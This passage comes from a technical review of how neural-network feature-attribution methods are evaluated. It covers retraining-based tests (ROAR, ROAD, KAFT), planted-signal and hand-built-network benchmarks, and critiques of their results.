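$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If some neighbours are missing too, the equations for the missing pixels form a system that a computer can solve quickly. The method then adds a little random noise, since a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the average of their surroundings. A generative model hid the masks even better, but it needs its own training and sometimes invented details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat.

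Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under each version of the test and computed the correlations between the rankings. The CIFAR-10 columns are the paper's main results, and the Food-101 columns come from its appendix:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
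| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Rong and colleagues leave out retraining because it hardly changes the ranking once the gaps are filled this way. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds to evaluate one method instead of 3,903, a reduction of about 99 percent.

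Retraining can be skipped on both datasets, at least for ranking attribution methods, but the original and retrained networks still differ in accuracy. After the top 10 percent of pixels according to integrated gradients with SmoothGrad were removed, the original CIFAR-10 network reached 67.7 percent accuracy and a retrained one reached 69.7 percent. After 90 percent were removed, the accuracies were 24.6 and 60.4 percent, so heavily altered images are still unlike those the original network was trained on.

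The claim that the two removal orders give consistent rankings is weaker. On Food-101, ROAD's two rankings were unrelated (−0.03), and those from the fixed colour agreed better (0.32). Rong and colleagues point out that the curves lie close together there, so small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because the two removal orders can measure different qualities. This second point also limits what we can conclude from the CIFAR-10 result. In the three-word model, the order that scored best on sufficiency scored worst on comprehensiveness, although both scores were computed correctly.

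### Features with negative scores stay in the image

Integrated gradients satisfies several axioms that researchers want from an attribution method, but it did worse than a random ranking of features in ROAR. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that it also performed poorly on CIFAR-10. The paper concluded that satisfying axioms is not enough and that methods need to be tested on benchmarks, whereas Cai and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is at fault.

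Their main explanation is the sign of the scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features that count against the predicted class are removed last, even if their scores are large in magnitude. Suppose that sky appears in 80 percent of aeroplane photographs and 40 percent of bird photographs, with equally many of each. Sky is evidence for an aeroplane, so it gets a positive score in aeroplane photographs and a negative one in bird photographs. ROAR therefore removes sky from the aeroplane photographs and leaves it in the bird photographs. Before the removal, one third of the photographs with sky showed birds. Afterwards all of them do, so the removal has created a strong clue that the retrained model can use to recognise birds.

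Cai and colleagues state a theorem that such features always become more informative about the class in which they remain. The theorem is too general because its proof uses an approximation that holds only when the test removes the feature from few images. Suppose three classes are equally common, and sky appears in 95 percent of aeroplane photographs, 10 percent of bird photographs and no frog photographs. Removing sky from the aeroplane photographs lowers the information it provides about birds from 0.11 to 0.05 bits. The effect still occurs in many cases, including the first example.

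Even the object itself can get negative scores. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, a feature that raises the logit for "bird" by 1 and the logit for "aeroplane" by 2 can lower the probability of "bird". The feature's correct attribution for that probability is then negative.

Ranking by absolute value would ensure that such features are removed. Hooker and colleagues had in effect tried this by squaring the scores, and the three basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. The sign of the scores can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

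### Keeping the top pixels and retraining less

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels. If the heatmap is good, the retrained model should have high accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed this version because most methods scored within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores, which made ROAR seem better at separating methods.

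They tested three methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of photographs, leaving 10 percent of the pixels each time. The table gives the accuracy after full retraining:

| Ranking | MNIST, bottom 10% left | MNIST, top 10% left | CIFAR-10, bottom | CIFAR-10, top | STL-10, bottom | STL-10, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | **78.6** | 78.6 | **63.3** | 63.3 | **60.2** | 60.2 |
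| Gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0 | **99.0** | 79.5 | **83.9** | 60.7 | **72.0** |

The "bottom" columns are ROAR, where lower is better, and random has the best score in all three. In the "top" columns, where higher is better, integrated gradients has the best score in all three, though its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs.

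Cai and colleagues also adjust the existing model instead of training a new one, to reduce computation and stay closer to the original model. The most restricted version, KAFT-C, freezes everything except the final classification layer and trains that layer on 10 percent of the data for a tenth of the usual time, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The frozen layers can't change to use features the model used to ignore, so redundancy should distort the result less. Integrated gradients again ranked first on the three small datasets.

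For ImageNet, they combined KAFT-C with a version that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The result is the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated gradients with noise | **30.07** | **30.05** |

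Some of ROAR's conclusions still hold after the change. Until the test had removed 70 percent of the image, keeping the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest gave lower accuracy on ResNet-50 than keeping random ones.

Cai and colleagues support their tests mainly by showing that integrated gradients scores best, as they expected from theory. But when it did badly on the Swin transformer, they looked for the fault in integrated gradients, proposing that gradients had levelled off along its path or that interacting features had cancelled out. Both explanations are plausible, but a poor result for integrated gradients then counts against ROAR in one experiment and against integrated gradients in another.

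Integrated gradients may also benefit from the removal rule. The tests replace pixels with the same reference value as the method, and Cai and colleagues argue that any other choice would bias the evaluation. Because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from this value, it gives a score of zero to every pixel that already equals the reference. On the digits, removing the 90 percent of pixels with the largest absolute scores gave an accuracy of exactly 11.35 percent in every run. This is the share of the most common digit in the test set, so the images were probably blank. Ranking the pixels by their difference from the reference, without using the network, would also produce blank images.

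Mask shape is the larger problem. Rong and colleagues warn that keeping only the highest-ranked pixels can make the mask leak more information about the class. If a method blanks out the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for another, the retrained model can reach perfect accuracy, which counts as the best score in this version of the test. Cai and colleagues didn't check for this. On CIFAR-10, retraining on either the top or the bottom tenth of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad gave about 84 percent accuracy, some 20 points more than a random tenth. Large negative scores could explain why the bottom tenth is so informative, but so could the shape of the mask. Freezing most of the network makes the shape harder to exploit, but nobody has measured by how much.

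### What retraining does to the circle

Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. ROAR also reduces the circularity described at the start. Occlusion measures how the original model reacts to missing pixels, but a ROAR score depends on what new models can learn without them, so an attribution method can't calculate that score from the original model alone.

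ROAR achieves this by measuring which features any model of the same design could use, rather than which features the original model uses. The best ranking can therefore be made without the original model. For example, someone who marked the bird in every Birdsnap photograph by hand as the most important region would probably get a good ROAR score for any classifier, including one that recognised the species by the background, unless the outline of the removed region revealed the species. ROAD and KAFT-C return to the original model to different degrees, which brings back the old difficulty. ROAD is an ordinary removal score with a better removal rule, so an occlusion method that filled in removed features the same way would again resemble the test used to score it.

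For some purposes, the accuracy of a retrained model is the right thing to measure. Before releasing a set of photographs, a hospital might black out regions so that nobody can train a network to identify the patients. An attacker would retrain on the altered photographs, so the hospital needs to know how accurate the retrained network could become, including whether it could identify patients from the shapes of the black regions.

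## Testing attributions against planted evidence

Retraining doesn't show which evidence the original model uses, so checking an attribution directly requires a model whose evidence is known in advance. One way to get such a model is to plant a signal in its training data without telling the attribution method what was planted, as Zhou and Shah did with inserted words. But it is hard to prove that the model uses the planted signal and not something else that leads to the same answers.

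### Random labels make the planted signal necessary

Suppose a researcher adds a timestamp to every X-ray labelled as cancer. A model trained on these images may learn to detect the timestamp, or it may learn to recognise tumours and ignore the timestamp. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) rule out the second possibility by changing the labels first. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. They then add the timestamp to the images whose new label is positive.

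If half of 1,000 X-rays show tumours and $r = 0.5$, about 250 of the 500 images with tumours get a positive label, and so do about 250 of the 500 without. A model that detects every tumour but ignores the timestamp is therefore about 50 percent accurate. No other use of the original picture can be expected to do better on new images, because a coin toss decided each label. The timestamp always matches the new label, so a model that detects it can reach 100 percent.

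With $r = 0.8$, a perfect tumour detector would be right 80 percent of the time. In general, a model that does not use the planted signal has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$, so a higher expected accuracy proves that the model uses the signal.

A model could still exceed this limit by luck on a small test set. For $N$ test images, the probability of reaching an accuracy of $p$ or more without the signal is at most

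$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

With 200 images and random labels, this is about 0.3 percent for an accuracy of 60 percent, and about $10^{-44}$ for 95 percent.

Earlier tests lacked this guarantee. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a dog-versus-bird classifier on images whose backgrounds always matched the label, and concluded that a correct attribution should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues later trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was accurate when shown either the background alone or the animal alone.

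A model can also use the absence of a signal as evidence. For example, it can classify an X-ray as negative because a corner is empty, and the correct attribution is then to that corner. The test therefore treats every place where a planted change could occur as a correct location, even if the image doesn't contain the change.

### Heatmaps that miss the planted region

The main experiment used photographs of easily confused bird species, random labels and a ResNet-34. One class received one of five changes: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. Of 100 trained models, 70 percent exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total attribution that fell within the planted region $F$, where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$:

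$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The expected share of attribution inside the region containing the planted change was close to 100 percent, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached it consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the image, compared with 40 percent for a random heatmap. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME's perturbations, for example, can hide a watermark but are unlikely to create one. As the models became more accurate during training, they had to rely more on the planted change, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear rise in attribution.

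The expected share of 100 percent is too strict for some of these changes, because pixels outside the region can contribute to the high accuracy, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues state. Suppose the photographs vary in brightness $n$, and the planted change dims the centre by $s$. The centre has brightness $n - s$ and the surroundings $n$. A model can subtract the centre from the surroundings to recover $s$ exactly, and it then depends on the surroundings as much as on the centre. In Hooker and colleagues' example, $x_3$ cancelled the noise in the same way. The low scores for watermarks are better evidence against the methods, because a model can recognise a watermark without such a comparison.

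When $r$ is above 0.5, the original picture also helps to predict the label, so the planted signal's correct share of the credit depends on how credit is defined. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values for accuracy. With $r = 0.8$, a perfect model gains 50 points of accuracy if the signal is added before the original picture and at least 20 if it is added after. The average is at least 35 points, so the signal should get at least 70 percent of the credit. Most heatmaps didn't follow this pattern as $r$ changed. However, a heatmap divides up one output, while these Shapley values divide up the accuracy over many images, so the comparison mixes two quantities.

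Attention weights did poorly on text. In beer reviews with random labels, every article became "the" for one label and "a" for the other, so only the articles predicted the label. A model with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the words in both directions, exceeded 97 percent accuracy. Yet articles received only 8.6 percent of its attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. An LSTM passes information about each word to the positions around it, so the attention may have fallen on neighbouring words, but the highlighted words would still mislead a reader.

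### A network with weights set by hand

High accuracy proves that a model uses something in the planted region, but not which part. The watermark in the bird photographs consisted of "IMG" and four digits, and a network that recognised only the "I" would be just as accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, therefore design the network as well as the data.

They first show that training a network on images containing an object doesn't ensure that the network uses that object. Each of two classes had one training image, with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The trained network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the edge objects. With only the central objects, its accuracy was 50 percent. They conclude that it ignored the centre, but this check is itself a removal test on two images. The general point holds without the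 check, because either object is enough to identify the class and nothing in the training forces the network to use both.

In their main task, each image contains patches of four colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the most common of the four. It begins with units that recognise whole numbers:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

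ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N$ is 1 only when $x = N$. Three such units detect a colour by its red, green and blue values, and later layers count the pixels of each colour. In the known answer, each pixel of the winning colour has a score of 1, each pixel of the other three colours has a score of −1, and the background has a score of 0.

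A method passes if its attributions have an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.5 against the planted evidence. Failing on one network disproves the claim that the method works for every network of that kind, but passing doesn't prove it.

| Method | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | With black as the replacement | With the true background colour |
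| LIME | With one standard way of dividing the image into segments | With two others, most clearly with the Segment Anything model |
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP | When positive and negative pixels count separately | When the sign doesn't matter |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, extremal masks | – | For positive pixels, against a smoothed answer |

The removal rule explains the failures of integrated gradients and occlusion. Black (0, 0, 0) looks nearly the same as the background (20, 20, 20), but Zhang and colleagues gave the network extra channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and disturb the output, to imitate how trained networks behave on off-distribution inputs. LIME failed because of the segmentation. DeepSHAP also used black as its reference, so the removal rule may have contributed to its sign errors.

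One could defend integrated gradients here, because turning a background pixel black changes this network's output. The known answer also depends on a choice of removal rule, since it measures importance relative to the background colour. That choice is natural in an artificial image with one background colour, but a photograph has no such colour.

Setting the weights by hand can also put some methods at a disadvantage. The function $I_N$ has a sharp peak at $N$, with a slope of 1 just below and −1 just above, so the gradient at every recognised colour depends on a software convention. Trained networks rarely operate exactly at such a point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

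### Known pixels and removal scores rank the methods differently

The same paper compares rankings based on the known answer with rankings based on removal scores. The first three columns of ranks are for the network that reacts to unfamiliar colours, and the last three are for a version that the paper describes as free of this effect.

| Method | Known pixels | Insertion | Deletion | Known pixels, second version | Insertion, second version | Deletion, second version |
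|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Extremal masks | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations with the known answer of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion on the first network, and 0.42 and 0.61 on the second. These figures don't match the printed ranks, which give −0.36 and −0.19 for the first network and 0.76 and 0.67 for the second. Both sets of figures show poor agreement for the first network, which reacts to unfamiliar colours, and better agreement for the second.

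Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the unfamiliar colours, but the deletion ranking is identical in both versions. Agreement changed only because the known-pixel ranking it was compared with used the positive pixels in the first version and all relevant pixels in the second. According to the appendix, the second network is still sensitive to unfamiliar colours. The experiment therefore doesn't establish why agreement improved.

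For the first network, integrated gradients ranked first on both removal scores but seventh of eight when scored against the known pixels. According to the paper's main text, both the method and the scores use black for removed pixels, and this shared rule would explain the difference. However, a list of settings in the appendix gives the true background colour for integrated gradients instead. One hand-built network is limited evidence, but the result fits the concern that a shared removal rule can raise a method's score without making its attributions more accurate.

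In another task, the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. The correlations were 0.94 for insertion and 0.98 for deletion, but this agreement is much less informative. Ordinary removal scores don't work well with remainders, so the adapted versions count how many of the changed pixels were white, which is the known answer itself.

### Objects pasted into scenes

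Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, only need to know that a feature matters more to one model than to another. They pasted 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for every combination. They then trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. An attribution method should give the object's pixels a higher score for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

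Yang and Kim verified this by removing the objects. The object model's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, while the scene model's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. The scene model's 94.0 percent accuracy on the original images supports the same conclusion without any removal. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a model that used only the object would be expected to name the scene correctly 10 percent of the time.

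Of the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the models. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same output for each model, with the edges of the dog always visible.

A second series of models varied how many of the 10 scene classes contained a dog. A dog is good evidence for a bamboo forest if dogs appear only there, but it becomes less informative as more classes contain dogs, and is no evidence once all of them do. Zhou and colleagues object that a model could still rely entirely on the forest, which also predicts the label perfectly. Again, the only evidence that the models used the dog comes from a removal test. When Yang and Kim removed the dog, accuracy on bamboo forests fell by 14 to 21 points for models trained with dogs in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points for models trained with dogs in seven or more. The series therefore distinguishes two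 levels of importance rather than ten.

Another of Yang and Kim's tests adds a dog-shaped pattern, optimised to leave the model's output almost unchanged, and checks whether the attribution of that area stays about the same. For most methods the attribution rose sharply in over 80 percent of images, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better. The test favours the gradient, which in a linear model is the same for every input and so passes automatically. Gradient times input might correctly give one part of the pattern +3 and another −3, which cancel in the output. But Yang and Kim discard negative scores, so the +3 counts as an error.

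### Do the results carry over to other models and data?

Planted signals are usually simple and confined to one place. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the result depends on the kind of signal. The study added artificial words to texts in three ways: a single word determined the label, a word counted only if another special word was present, or the order of two words determined the label. It mixed these examples with ordinary ones, so the models also had to classify normal text. All the models reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy on texts whose labels depended only on the planted words, while models trained without the planted words got 50 percent.

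The table shows precision for the planted words, as in Zhou and Shah's test. "Gradient" is the length of each word's gradient vector. The film reviews in IMDB are about ten times as long as those in SST-2.

| Method and model | SST-2, single word | SST-2, word in context | SST-2, word order | IMDB, single word | IMDB, word in context | IMDB, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
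| Gradient, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient was the best of these methods for BERT but the worst for the LSTM on most of the two-word signals. For the LSTM, gradient times input found all the planted words when the signal was a single word, but only 35 percent of the words in context on IMDB. Averaging the components of the gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered BERT's precision on single words from 0.99 to about 0.4. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences may be noise, but a good result with one planted signal doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

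Yang and Kim concede that success on their images doesn't guarantee success on natural ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. They give no data for this, but it is plausible as a rule of thumb. One result that doesn't fit is that gradient times input scored lower on single words (0.29) than on words in context (0.58) for BERT on SST-2. Finding one of the two words in the in-context test earned half credit, which may account for part of the difference.

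A test can also favour one definition of importance over others. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that gradients are unsuitable as the correct answer when testing methods that divide the output among the features. Tests that check only whether a method finds the planted features avoid part of this problem, since any reasonable definition should credit features the model needs and not those it ignores.

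Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of behaviour. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors, hidden triggers that control a model's predictions, as the known evidence. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial data with hand-built networks that each isolate one behaviour, such as two features that cancel each other out. One network depends on a feature whose value is zero, like a heart rate of zero in a patient whose heart has stopped. Gradient times input always gives this feature a score of 0, however much it matters. The benchmark also includes a text test with planted triggers and supports language models.

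*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reverses the design by using text in which no word or position should indicate the class. A method that still systematically scores certain words or positions higher is suspect. The paper checks whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness identify the same methods as unfaithful.

There is little direct evidence on whether results from planted evidence transfer to natural data. Zhang and colleagues applied their methods to VGG16 on ImageNet photographs and saw similar behaviour, such as DeepSHAP giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Nobody knows the correct attributions for those photographs, so the comparison relies on how the heatmaps look. This also makes it hard to test whether a ranking on planted evidence predicts the ranking on natural data.

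Zhou and colleagues suggest a use that depends less on results carrying over to other settings. Before explaining the model of interest, a developer trains another model that must use a known signal and checks that the chosen attribution method finds it. A hospital worried that its model relies on timestamps could plant timestamps in its own X-rays and train the same kind of network on them. If the heatmaps don't highlight the planted timestamps, the hospital has good reason not to trust a heatmap from the real model that shows no reliance on timestamps. If they do, the hospital has evidence that the method can detect timestamps of that kind, but not that it can detect a subtler signal, such as a difference between two scanners.
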